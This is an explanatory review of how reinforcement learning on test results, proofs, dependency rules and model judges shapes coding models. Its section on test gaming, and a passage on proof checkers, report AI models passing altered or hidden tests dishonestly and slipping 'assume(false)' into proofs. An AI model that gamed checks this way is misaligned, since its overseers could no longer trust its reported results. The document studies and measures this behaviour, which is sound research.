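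## Training experiments: what reinforcement learning on test results teaches

Developers train coding models with the same kind of tests they use to grade them, so what the tests miss may affect how the models write code. How developers turn test results into a training signal determines which differences between two solutions can influence the model.

### From eight patches to a training signal

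The most common form of RLVR for code is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It has four steps:

1. The model attempts one task several times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program runs the tests on each attempt and gives it a reward, usually 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's spread (the standard deviation).
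4. Training makes attempts with a positive result more likely and attempts with a negative result less likely.

The result of the third step is called the advantage. For attempt i with reward rᵢ, it is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all r) / spread of all r

Suppose a model writes eight patches for the user whose calendar shows her as free during a trip, and the hidden tests check only what the page displays. Four patches pass, so the mean is 0.5 and the spread is also 0.5:

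| Patch | Tests | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects `merge_ranges` in one line | Pass | +1 |
| Corrects it with forty tangled lines | Pass | +1 |
| Leaves the function faulty and recalculates the busy periods on the page | Pass | +1 |
| Keeps the end date of the longer entry, which is wrong for some overlaps | Pass | +1 |
| Corrects the function, but the page shows "1–10 March" where a test expects "1 to 10 March" | Fail | −1 |
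| Three patches that still show her as free | Fail | −1 each |

Training encourages the first four patches equally, although one is untidy, one is in the wrong place and one is a false pass. It discourages the fifth, a false fail, as strongly as the three that don't work.

If a share s of the attempts pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of √((1 − s)/s) and each failing one has −√(s/(1 − s)). When only one patch in eight passes, it gets +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. A single incorrect patch that passes the tests on a hard task therefore has more influence than a correct patch on an easy one. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. A task that the model reliably passes therefore provides no further training signal, even if the model's code is clumsy.

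In the fourth step, training compares the probability of an attempt under the updated model with its probability under the model that wrote it. If ρᵢ is the ratio of the two, then the objective that Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, maximise is, slightly simplified,

average of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β × (distance from a reference model)

The clipping limits how much a single update can change the model, and the last term keeps the model close to an earlier version. Basic GRPO gives every word of an attempt the same advantage, so when a patch passes, its pointless lines become more likely along with its useful ones.

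Tests can still reward tidy code indirectly. Suppose half the patches in each sampled group pass, with an advantage of +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. If tidy patches pass 60% of the time and tangled ones 40%, a tidy patch has an average advantage of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and a tangled one has −0.2. Over many tasks, the model would learn to write tidier code without any direct reward for it. How much it learns depends on how strongly tidiness affects the chance of passing, and that effect may be close to zero in a patch of a few lines.

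### What earns a reward at each level

Many training tasks for single functions come from programming contests, where the problem statement specifies the right output for every input and tests run quickly. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and recommends test results as the main reward wherever the code can run. Some of the methods it covers add partial credit, for example when the code's structure resembles a reference solution.

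Training collections for repository changes, such as SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym, use SWE-bench's format. Together AI trained *DeepSWE* (2025), a coding model unrelated to the benchmark of the same name, on 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks. A patch earned a reward of 1 if it passed a selection of the project's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. SWE-bench's official grading allows 30 minutes, so the training check was less thorough than the final one.

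Wei and colleagues avoided running code altogether. Their reward is −1 for an answer in the wrong format and otherwise a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the text of the patch matches the patch that the maintainers merged. This made it possible to draw training tasks from about 11 million pull requests, most of which come without a working test environment. But similar text can behave differently:

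```python
# The maintainers' fix
merged[-1] = (merged[-1][0], max(merged[-1][1], end))

# Almost the same text, but wrong
merged[-1] = (merged[-1][0], min(merged[-1][1], end))
```

The wrong line would earn nearly the full reward, more than a correct fix that used an `if` statement instead. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage valid alternatives. They also tried a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, but the average reward was still about zero at the end of training because developers can write the same fix in so many ways.

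Text similarity has one advantage over tests, because it depends on where an edit is made. A patch that recalculates the busy periods on the display page shares little text with the maintainers' fix to `merge_ranges`, so it would score poorly even if it passed every test. The reward therefore favours the maintainers' structure, whether or not it was good.

Training an agent on a series of changes to the same code could reward good structure. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark in which an agent keeps building on its own code. Each step scores 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise, and most steps also retest earlier features. If training gave early edits some credit for success at later steps, designs that make later changes easier would receive more reward. The paper doesn't report such training, and the effect might be weak over a few steps. In the experiment by Orlanski and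 colleagues, structural erosion barely predicted whether an agent would pass the next checkpoint.

| What the model produces | Reward | Does it reward good structure? |
|---|---|---|
| A function | Contest tests pass | No |
| A repository change | Project tests pass | Only if structure affects the tests |
| | Text resembles the merged patch | It rewards the maintainers' structure |
| A series of changes | Tests pass at every step | Indirectly, if structure affects later steps |

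None of these rewards scores architecture directly.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to current repository training

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model of the same name, said that long evaluation times made reinforcement learning inefficient for software engineering. DeepSeek had therefore not used it extensively there, and R1 had not improved greatly on its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3. Wei and colleagues list SWE-bench Verified scores of 42.0% for V3 and 49.2% for R1 with the same agent program.

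Later projects used more computing power to run tests. At each training step, Together AI ran 512 containers at once. Parallel experiments created thousands more and crashed the software that managed them, so the team moved the work to a cluster that could use more than 1,000 processor cores. After 200 steps, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 23% to 42%. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) still describes test execution as an important bottleneck.

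Other experiments have since reported gains with different models and rewards. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changed how much each test counts. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) corrected errors in the training tasks. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) and *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write tests as well as patches.

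| Experiment | Starting model | SWE-bench Verified before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Qwen3-32B | 23% | 42% |
| Xu and colleagues, pass/fail reward | Qwen3-30B | 26.0% | 34.6% |
| Xu and colleagues, CodeLift reward | Qwen3-30B | 26.0% | 38.3% |
| Mohsin and colleagues, 270 tasks | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 31.9% | 43.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, uncorrected tasks, 397 tasks | Qwen3.5-9B | 57.2% | 60.2% |
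| Tao and colleagues, patches without test feedback | Qwen3.5-35B | 61.2% | 68.3% |

The rows differ in agent programs, tasks and training, so only the change within each row is informative. Mohsin and colleagues first had the model imitate selected attempts, which accounts for 3.3 of the 11.1 points. All of these models are small or mid-sized by current standards.

The scores come from tests much like those used to reward the models during training. They show that the models learned to pass more tests on tasks they had not trained on, but they do not measure whether the passing patches became easier to maintain.

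A large gain in test results may come largely from better formatting. In one comparison, Wei and colleagues gave each model the files that needed editing and asked for a single patch. The original Llama model repaired 5.4% of the issues, and the one trained with reinforcement learning repaired 34.8%. However, the original model formatted its answer correctly only 12.2% of the time, compared with 95.6% after training. Among the issues for which its format was correct, the original model repaired 44% and the trained model 36%. These figures suggest that much of the gain came from learning to format the answer. They don't show that training made the model worse at repairs, because the original may have got the format right mainly on easier issues. A third model, which learned by imitating worked examples, repaired 29.6%, so reinforcement learning added about five points over a model with the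 same formatting skill.

Together AI also noticed that its model began to consider unusual inputs and to look for existing tests that its patch might break. These are only examples, but they fit the reward, which the model loses if its patch breaks other behaviour that the selected tests cover.

The reward also encouraged some bad habits. An agent might fix the bug in its first ten steps and then edit random files until it ran out of time. If the tests still passed, training reinforced the random edits too, and performance could eventually collapse. Together AI therefore excluded attempts that reached a limit on time, length or steps, so the agent learned only from attempts it had ended itself.

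### Changing how much each test counts

A pass/fail reward gives the same score to a patch that nearly works and one that does nothing. Rewarding each patch for the share of tests it passes allows partial credit, but it also gives a high score to an empty patch, because most tests in a repository check behaviour that already works. In a SWE-bench task with the median numbers of tests, one fail-to-pass and 51 pass-to-pass, an empty patch passes 98% of them.

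Xu and colleagues identify three problems with the share of tests passed. Several tests may check the same behaviour, so it counts several times. Tests of existing behaviour outnumber tests of the requested change. Easy tests also outnumber hard ones. Their method, CodeLift, puts tests into one group if they give the same results across all the current patches, and puts patches into one group if they pass the same tests. A test group's weight is

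weight = share of patch groups that fail it / sum of these shares over all test groups

A patch's score is the total weight of the test groups it passes. Suppose four patches face the 52 tests, and ten of the existing tests concern cancelled entries:

| Patch | New test | Ten cancellation tests | 41 other tests | Share passed | CodeLift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patches that change nothing useful | Fail | Pass | Pass | 98% | 0.5 |
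| Fixes the trip but breaks cancellation | Pass | Fail | Pass | 81% | 0.5 |
| Fixes the trip and breaks nothing | Pass | Pass | Pass | 100% | 1 |

One of the three patch groups fails the new test, and another fails the cancellation tests, so each of those two test groups has a weight of one half. Every patch passes the other 41 tests, so they have a weight of zero. The average share of tests passed is 94%, so a reward based on it would encourage the two useless patches. The average CodeLift score is 0.625, so CodeLift discourages them.

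CodeLift also scores the code partway through an attempt, when the agent pauses to run its own tests. If the agent fixes the bug and later breaks something, training can give the early steps more credit than the late ones.

In the experiment, training collapsed when the reward was the plain share of tests passed. With a version of that reward that balanced old and new behaviour, the trained model scored 34.5% on SWE-bench Verified, about the same as with the pass/fail reward, compared with 38.3% with CodeLift. On the Python tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, which involve more files, the model scored 12.2% before training, 16.5% after training with the pass/fail reward and 20.2% with CodeLift. The best alternative, another method of weighting tests, reached 19.5%, only 0.7 points below CodeLift.

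A model can therefore learn more from the same tests when the reward uses them better. But CodeLift gives the most weight to tests that few patches pass, and its results don't rule out that some of these tests are hard to pass because they reject correct patches.

### Repairing the rewards in SWE-Gym

Zhang and colleagues examined how common such tests are in training data. They used two families of language models to assess every assertion (a single check within a test) in the fail-to-pass tests of SWE-Gym. They confirmed a suspected unfair assertion only when an AI agent wrote a different fix that followed the issue and the tests rejected it.

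Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55% had at least one test that rejected correct fixes. In the sample of original tasks used for training, the figure was 74% for tasks the starting model never solved and 20% for those it sometimes solved. Two human reviewers checked 45 of the suspect assertions and both agreed with the models on 33, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Labels that human annotators had given some of the tasks in a separate project showed the same pattern.

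Tasks with no passing attempts do little harm during training, because a group of eight attempts that all score zero gives no training signal. Tasks with unfair tests that the model never solved made up 11.1% of the groups but only 0.9% of those that affected the model. Tasks with unfair tests that the model sometimes solved made up 19.5% of the groups that affected it.

One of those tasks was to add a warning to the data-analysis library pandas, but the task description didn't give the wording. The hidden test required the maintainers' exact sentence. In one group of eight patches, all added a warning, but only two reproduced that sentence. Four others failed only because of the wording. Under the standard formula, the two passing patches get +1.73 each and the other six get −0.58 each, so training on this group mainly rewards knowing the maintainers' sentence.

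Zhang and colleagues then trained the same model on several sets of 512 tasks. The "audited" set left out tasks with unfair tests, or added the missing requirement to the description. The "hardened" set was the same but had extra tests on 143 tasks to catch wrong patches. A fourth set replaced the original tasks that the model never solved with easier ones:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro |
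|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited and hardened | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Each figure is an average of three training runs. Training on the audited tasks beat training on the original ones by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on Pro, each a little under two standard errors. Averaged over both benchmarks, every run with audited tasks gained more than every run with original tasks. This is moderately good evidence that fairer rewards train a better model. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had repaired descriptions, and most of the change came from replacing flawed tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of repairs.

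The extra tests had only a limited effect. About 26% of the passing patches that Zhang and colleagues sampled were wrong, and the new tests caught a quarter of a sample of these errors. Rewards fell by 13 points on the tasks with the new tests. But when the researchers ran those tests on patches from models trained without them, they found that training with the tests had raised the pass rate by only 0.4 and 1.8 points in the two runs they compared.

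False passes may still matter in training. The extra tests covered only some tasks and some errors, and the final benchmarks can also accept wrong patches, so an improvement in correctness might not raise the scores. Zhang and colleagues mention a separate project that strengthened the tests on 4,889 tasks and reported a gain, though from single training runs.

Reinforcement learning can also improve the tests a model writes for its own use. Tao and colleagues rewarded a model for tests that fail on the original code, pass with the reference patch and separate right patches from wrong ones. After imitation and reinforcement learning, the share of its tests that met the first two conditions rose from 22.2% to 62.2%. Before training, feedback from the model's tests lowered the repair agent's score from 61.2% to 57.3%. After both the test writer and the repair agent were trained, the feedback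 raised the score from 68.3% to 72.6%.

Mohsin and colleagues had a similar result. On a fixed set of patches, their model's tests rejected 73.0% of the wrong patches after imitation learning and 87.4% after reinforcement learning, which also led the tests to accept more of the correct patches. In both projects, the benchmarks' own tests determined which patches counted as correct, so the trained models may have learned some of those tests' mistakes.

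### Rewards for quality

A reward based only on passing tests treats tidy and tangled patches the same, so an obvious remedy is to score quality too. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) adds a weighted score from Ruff, a Python linter, to other rewards. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares five rewards, including one based on Pylint that it applies only to syntactically valid code.

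A quality score can't replace tests. A version of `merge_ranges` that returns its input unchanged has no duplicated lines, has a cyclomatic complexity of 1 and triggers no warnings from most linters. Training on quality alone would favour it over a working version with one awkward loop. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, reports that some policies learned to emit trivial code when the reward was a single automatic quality score.

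One safeguard is to count quality only when the tests pass. Masud and colleagues describe Posterior-GRPO, which does this with a learned score for the model's reasoning. In the calendar example, suppose a passing patch earns 1 and a tidy passing patch earns an extra 0.1. If two tidy and two tangled patches pass and four fail, the advantages are +1.09 for the tidy patches, +0.90 for the tangled ones and −1.00 for the failing ones. The bonus gives tidy patches a modest edge, and no failing patch can benefit from it.

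If all eight patches pass and four are tidy, the rewards are 1.1 for the tidy patches and 1.0 for the rest. The mean is 1.05 and the spread is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The small bonus now has as much influence as the difference between working and broken code. This is useful if the quality score is right, because the model can still learn from tasks it has already mastered. If the score is mostly noise, dividing by the spread amplifies the noise. Together AI's version of GRPO skips that division and only subtracts the mean, so the advantages in this example would be only ±0.05.

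The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's models, evaluates web pages and other visual work with rubrics covering function, layout, appearance and ease of use. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team reports that a model judge is easy to exploit with longer answers if it only reads the code. A judge that operates the finished page in a browser resists this better, because additional code doesn't help unless it changes what a user would see. But a judge that looks only at the page can't tell whether the code will be easy to modify.

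The team also had an AI agent inspect whole programs against their specifications. Choosing training examples based on the agent's assessments worked better than choosing them at random. For everyday coding tasks, the team drew signals from users' reactions and reports a gain of 13.3 points on a private benchmark. User feedback could in principle capture maintenance problems, since users return to their code and complain, but most of those complaints would come long after the edit that caused them.

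A better linter or rubric score doesn't prove that code quality improved, because the model may have learned only what the scorer rewards. Independent checks are rare. Only 70 of the studies in Kadam's review measured any aspect of quality other than the one they were trying to improve.

### How often models game the tests

Training can make test gaming more common, because a pass that exploits the check earns the same reward as an honest one.

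*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures gaming with coding tasks whose tests have been altered to contradict their descriptions. No correct solution can pass, so every pass is a sign of gaming. Leading models frequently passed, and stronger models generally passed more often. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, excludes 54 of 348 repository tasks in one group and 66 of 348 in another because the altered test files were broken. If a model can't pass a broken test file even by gaming it, including those tasks makes the measured rate of gaming too low.

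Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used tasks that can be solved honestly. Agents built 30 programs, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel, and could run visible tests of individual features. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as real use would. The measure of gaming is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

All the models passed nearly all of the visible tests, but the gaps varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, so some large programs had small gaps.

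Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad, because an agent that builds two features honestly but makes a mistake in how they interact would also have a gap. SpecBench is therefore better evidence about false passes in large programs than about reward hacking. The result fits the earlier arithmetic on joint states.

Stronger models had smaller gaps on SpecBench, but this does not necessarily contradict the ImpossibleBench results. SpecBench tasks have honest solutions, which a stronger model is more likely to find. On an impossible task, greater skill can only help a model pass dishonestly. A more capable model could therefore game fewer ordinary tasks and still be better at gaming tests when it has no honest way to pass.

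Neither benchmark trains a model, so neither shows that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour. The Qwen Team's results come closer to showing this. The team filtered out tasks with unclear descriptions or mismatched tests and monitored how agents passed the tests. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by gaming fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If the two shares add up to the usual score, that score fell from about 69% to 61%, so anyone who looked only at the test results would have concluded that the countermeasures had made the model worse.

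### Whether models are strong because answers can be checked

The AI researchers Andrej Karpathy and Jason Wei have both argued that AI systems become strong at tasks whose answers can be checked. Their view suggests that models write correct functions because training can use tests to reward correctness, and that they are weaker at architecture because training has no comparable way to reward it.

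Experiments support part of this argument. Several models passed more repository tests after reinforcement learning, and Zhang and colleagues' comparison of matched training sets suggests that fairer tests produce a better model. The claim about architecture is an inference from the reward formula. None of the experiments in this section compares the maintainability of passing solutions before and after training on tests alone, so they don't show whether such training improves design, worsens it or leaves it unchanged.

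A gain in test results doesn't prove that a model learned the skill from the tests. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which random rewards raised some models' mathematics scores, apparently by drawing out abilities the models already had. They therefore compare models trained on different sets with one another as well as with the starting model.

Measurement is also a problem, because researchers can most easily demonstrate strength where an automatic check exists. Models would therefore appear strongest on checkable tasks even if their other skills had improved just as much. Kadam's results across 13 current models don't fit a simple version of the theory either. Maintainability, which is hard to check, rose with general capability, but efficiency, which a computer can measure easily, did not. Developers may rarely reward efficiency in training, in which case improvement depends on which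 checks they actually use.

Another explanation is the data a model reads before reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues trained an experimental model with only 8 billion parameters on a large number of raw pull requests. It reached 31.0% on SWE-bench Verified without their reinforcement learning, close to the 32.0% of a model four times its size trained on successful attempts at SWE-Gym tasks. Pull requests also contain many examples of good and bad structure, so a model can learn about design from them without any check. The table of training gains is consistent with this explanation, since starting scores range from 23% to 61% while training adds between 3 and 19 points. But the starting models may already have had reinforcement learning, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the data.

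Models might also struggle with large codebases because they can't take in enough text at once. Together AI tested its model on SWE-bench Verified with limits from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens (word fragments). Raising the limit beyond 32,000 added at most two points to its score. Context length was therefore not the main obstacle for that model on this benchmark, where most patches are short. The result is weaker evidence about programs whose relevant parts don't fit within any of these limits.

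Clarifying vague task descriptions raised the pass rate more than any of the training in the earlier table. When Zhang and colleagues added missing requirements to SWE-Gym tasks, the starting model, with no training, passed an average of 2.1 more attempts out of eight, a gain of 26 percentage points. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of passes from zero to seven out of eight. The comparison covers only tasks that the audit had found to be missing a requirement, so the effect on ordinary tasks would be smaller. Still, it shows that the model failed some attempts because the description left out something the tests checked, not because it lacked skill.

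Skills learned through checkable training transfer to tasks it does not cover. After training only on repository issues, Wei and colleagues' model improved from 76.2% to 79.9% on HumanEval+, which tests single functions, and from 70.9% to 73.7% on mathematics when graded without strict formatting rules. DeepSeek-R1 scored seven points higher than V3 on repository issues after training that concentrated on mathematics and contest code. CodeLift trained mostly on single-file changes and raised scores on tasks that span several files.

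The gains from reinforcement learning transferred only partly to other benchmarks. Mohsin and colleagues' model improved on two other repository benchmarks. On the 113 long tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark, it earned more partial credit after training but fully solved none of them before or after. All of these tasks also have checkable answers. A model that learns to track how one function affects another may well divide programs into parts more sensibly too, but these scores don't measure that.

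## Trials of stronger checks: proofs, structural rules and model judges

Formal proof can cover all inputs, including untested ones. Tests can't detect how a program is structured, but developers can check this by writing rules about which parts may depend on which, or by having a language model grade the code against written criteria.

### How a proof covers every input

A formal specification states in logical notation what code must do. For `merge_ranges`, it could require that for every list of ranges R and every day d,

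d lies in some range of merge_ranges(R) ⇔ d lies in some range of R

as long as no range in R ends before it starts. The function may then neither free a busy day nor make a free day busy.

Nobody can try every list, but a proof can follow the loop. The claim to prove is that, after each pass, `merged` covers exactly the days of the ranges processed so far. This is true at the start, when there are no ranges. Now suppose it is true before some pass, the last busy period runs from a to b, and the next range runs from s to e. The function has sorted the ranges, so s is not earlier than a. There are two cases:

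- If s is after b, the function adds a new period from s to e, which covers the right days.
- If s is on or before b, the two ranges together cover every day from a to the later of b and e. The faulty function records a to e.

In the second case, the faulty function is right only if e is not earlier than b, which nothing guarantees. The proof therefore fails because cases like the workshop inside the trip are possible, even if nobody thought of such an example. With the repaired line, both cases work, so each pass keeps the claim true and the claim holds for lists of any length.

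A proof checker is a program that confirms every step of such an argument. In the languages Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver finds many of the steps, while in Lean the author supplies more of them. Rice's theorem still applies, because the checker rejects a correct program if nobody has found a proof for it.

This specification accepts a calendar whether it joins a range ending on 5 March to one starting on 6 March or keeps them separate. A test that expects one particular list would reject one of these. But the specification also accepts a function that returns a separate one-day range for each busy day, so the conference and the holiday would appear as nine entries. A proof shows that the code meets its specification, but people still have to judge whether the specification describes what they want.

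### Verified systems and their edges

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that the programs it produces behave as their source code requires. Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested it alongside ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

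The bugs Csmith found in CompCert were outside the proof or in its assumptions. Some were in the part that reads the source code, which the proof did not yet cover. In another case, CompCert produced a PowerPC instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the formal description of the processor left out that limit. Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages in about six years of processor time, whereas the other compilers had many in theirs.

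This is strong evidence that proof can work for a whole program. As with type checking, results for individual modules can be combined, because a module can rely on another module's proved specification. However, compilers suit this method unusually well, since their input and output languages have detailed definitions that rarely change.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that run across several machines. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. None were in the verified protocols, the rules by which the machines coordinate, although unverified systems often have bugs there. Most were in the thin layer of ordinary code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the users. The rest were in the specifications and in the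 tools that run the proofs.

The calendar could fail in the same way. The proof of `merge_ranges` assumes that the second date in a range is the last busy day. If the database supplies the first free day instead, the proof is still valid but the page is wrong. Verified programs therefore still need tests, particularly of the assumptions made where verified and unverified code meet.

### Verified code written by AI

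Few projects use formal proof, because writing proofs takes far more work than writing the code. AI systems could change that. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for code and a proof that the code met them. Each model usually had five attempts per task and saw the proof checker's error messages between attempts.

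| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The best-known results, 82%, 44% and 27%, come from the last column, so no single model achieved them. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, a period of fast progress. On an older set of Dafny tasks, where the code already exists and the model only has to help the checker complete the proof, the best single result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025.

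Most of the tasks ask for one function, and a typical solution has fewer than 100 lines. A few require several functions, such as ones that add items to a data structure called a heap and remove them in sorted order, and a proof that the functions work together. Success became less likely as solutions got longer. Bursuc and colleagues leave formal specifications for tasks like those in SWE-bench to future work.

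*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, comes closer to that level with Dalek Bench, in which a model completes or repairs Lean proofs inside an existing repository. The benchmark tests whether a model can prove properties of a larger program, but not whether it can design and verify one from scratch.

In the vericoding benchmark, the model that writes the code doesn't write the specification. Some specifications came from people, and language models produced many others by translating programming problems, library documentation or specifications in another proof language. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poorly translated ones. So for roughly a quarter of the sample, the proof doesn't show that the code does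 what the original task intended, although the code might still be right.

Models can also game a proof checker. They can add a line such as `assume(false)`, which makes the checker accept a contradiction, from which it can prove anything. They can also replace the required result with the condition "true". The benchmark's scripts block both tricks, but a script can't determine whether a proof that avoids them concerns the right property.

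A team would have to settle the open question about reminders and time zones before it could prove a calendar correct, and settling it is useful in itself. But a proof, like a test, doesn't show whether the code has one date module or twenty copies of it.

### A rule about dependencies

Suppose the calendar has three layers: an interface layer that builds the pages, a bookings layer that applies the rules about rooms and times, and a database layer that stores entries. The team decides that the interface layer may not call the database. With Import Linter, a tool for Python, it can write the rule like this:

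```ini
[importlinter]
root_package = team_calendar

[importlinter:contract:1]
name = The interface layer may not call the database
type = forbidden
source_modules =
    team_calendar.interface
forbidden_modules =
    team_calendar.database
allow_indirect_imports = True
```

The tool reads the import statements in every file, works out which modules use which, and reports an error if a file in the interface layer imports the database layer. The last line of the rule allows the interface to reach the database through the bookings layer. The check takes seconds, so a team can apply it to every patch, however large the program is, and it covers files that no test runs. The imports also reveal circular dependencies, where two modules need each other, so programmers can't easily change or reuse either one alone.

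A patch can follow the rule but defeat its purpose. An agent could add this function to the bookings layer:

```python
def run_query(sql):
    return database.execute(sql)
```

Every page could then send its own database commands through `run_query`. No file would break the rule, but a change to the database's tables could require edits to every page.

The rule also can't show whether these three layers are a good division. Twenty copies of the merging code, all in the interface layer, would satisfy it. The weaker version of Parnas's index program might too, because its modules depend on one another through a shared memory layout and not necessarily through imports. Which division is better depends on which changes are coming. To allow booking by the hour, the team might have to edit all three layers, whereas dividing the program by subject, with one module for rooms and another for reminders,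 might keep some other changes in one place.

Rules can also fail acceptable code. For example, a rule against pages contacting the database directly would fail an administrator's page that does so with good reason, to show whether the database is running. The team then has to add an exception, and someone has to judge whether it is justified.

### Refactoring with behaviour held fixed

Refactoring means changing the structure of code without changing what it does. Existing tests can show that a refactoring broke something, but they would also pass if the agent changed nothing. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines tests with rubrics. Its refactoring benchmark has 70 tasks, and the expected patches change 35 to 2,073 lines. On average, these patches are twice as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro and 30 times as long as those in SWE-bench Verified.

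An attempt succeeds only if it passes all the tests and a model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, finds that it meets every mandatory criterion. The average task has 18 tests and 17.4 criteria, and some of the criteria are optional. Three experts reviewed each task, and the team dropped any criterion that at least two considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

One task, shown on the leaderboard page of Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, concerns an email service. The code that deletes a customer's domain is in the middle of a page's controller, and the agent has to move it into a separate function. Some of the published criteria would be easy to check without a language model:

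| Criterion | How a conventional tool could check it |
|---|---|
| Creates `delete_custom_domain` in a particular file | Search the code |
| Calls the new function from the controller | Search the code |
| Removes all four unused imports | Run a linter |
| Keeps the deletion feature | Run a test that deletes a domain |
| Leaves the two parameters of the deletion job unchanged | Run a test that inspects the job |

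The judge is still useful because it saves the task's author from writing five separate checks and can accept harmless differences that an exact search would reject. But in this example it mainly confirms facts about the patch, which is easier than judging whether a design is good.

If tests were the only check, every model would have succeeded on 60% to 80% of the tasks. Scale Labs reports that weaker models met all the mandatory criteria on less than 35% of tasks and stronger ones on up to 55%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score in the paper, 48.6%, and by mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 led the leaderboard with 54.8%, plus or minus about 7 points. Tests can therefore miss large differences in how completely models restructure code.

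The most common failure is unfinished work. In one task for k6, a load-testing tool, the agent must replace two methods with a single new one and delete code that is no longer needed. Claude Opus 4.7 did this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left both old ones in place, along with two variables that only those methods used. It also failed a hidden test because its new method reran a module instead of reusing the first result.

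Models are also improving quickly at refactoring. On 30 of the tasks, the success rate rose from under 20% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 45% with Claude Opus 4.7, released eight months later, and both the test and rubric results improved. Moving code to a better place was the easiest type of task, and the leading systems succeeded at it 57% to 67% of the time. On tasks that break up a large, tangled piece of code, the newest models succeeded 49% to 51% of the time, compared with 34% for older ones.

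These scores measure how well an agent carries out a restructuring that somebody else chose. The task describes the problem, and in 64% of cases it also specifies the new interface. Another part of Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* has 124 questions about existing programs, 35% of them on architecture and system design. One is about the order in which a mail server retries a connection that keeps timing out. A good answer shows that the agent understands how the system works, but involves no design decision.

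Other refactoring tasks are larger. One in *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) requires coordinated changes to 244 files of NASA's F' flight software framework. A person would need a long time to review such a patch, so good model judges would be especially valuable there.

### How well judges agree with people

The usual measure of agreement between two graders is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

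κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raghavendra and colleagues compared three model judges with people on 200 yes-or-no criteria. Agreement was 0.78, 0.84 and 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. They chose the judge with the highest value, Claude Opus 4.5. If half the criteria were met, 0.88 would mean that the judge and people agreed on 94% of them.

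That is high for a single criterion, but an attempt has to meet all the mandatory ones. If the judge had an independent 94% chance of grading each criterion correctly, a perfect patch with ten mandatory criteria would pass only 54% of the time. The real rate is probably higher, because errors probably cluster on borderline criteria and the reference solutions pass every check. Still, some failures on the benchmark may be the judge's mistakes. The 200 gradings also covered all three parts of SWE Atlas, so they don't show how accurate the judge is on refactoring alone.

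The judge is also very consistent. In five runs on answers to the codebase questions, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of criteria. But a judge can make the same mistake every time, so consistency doesn't prove accuracy.

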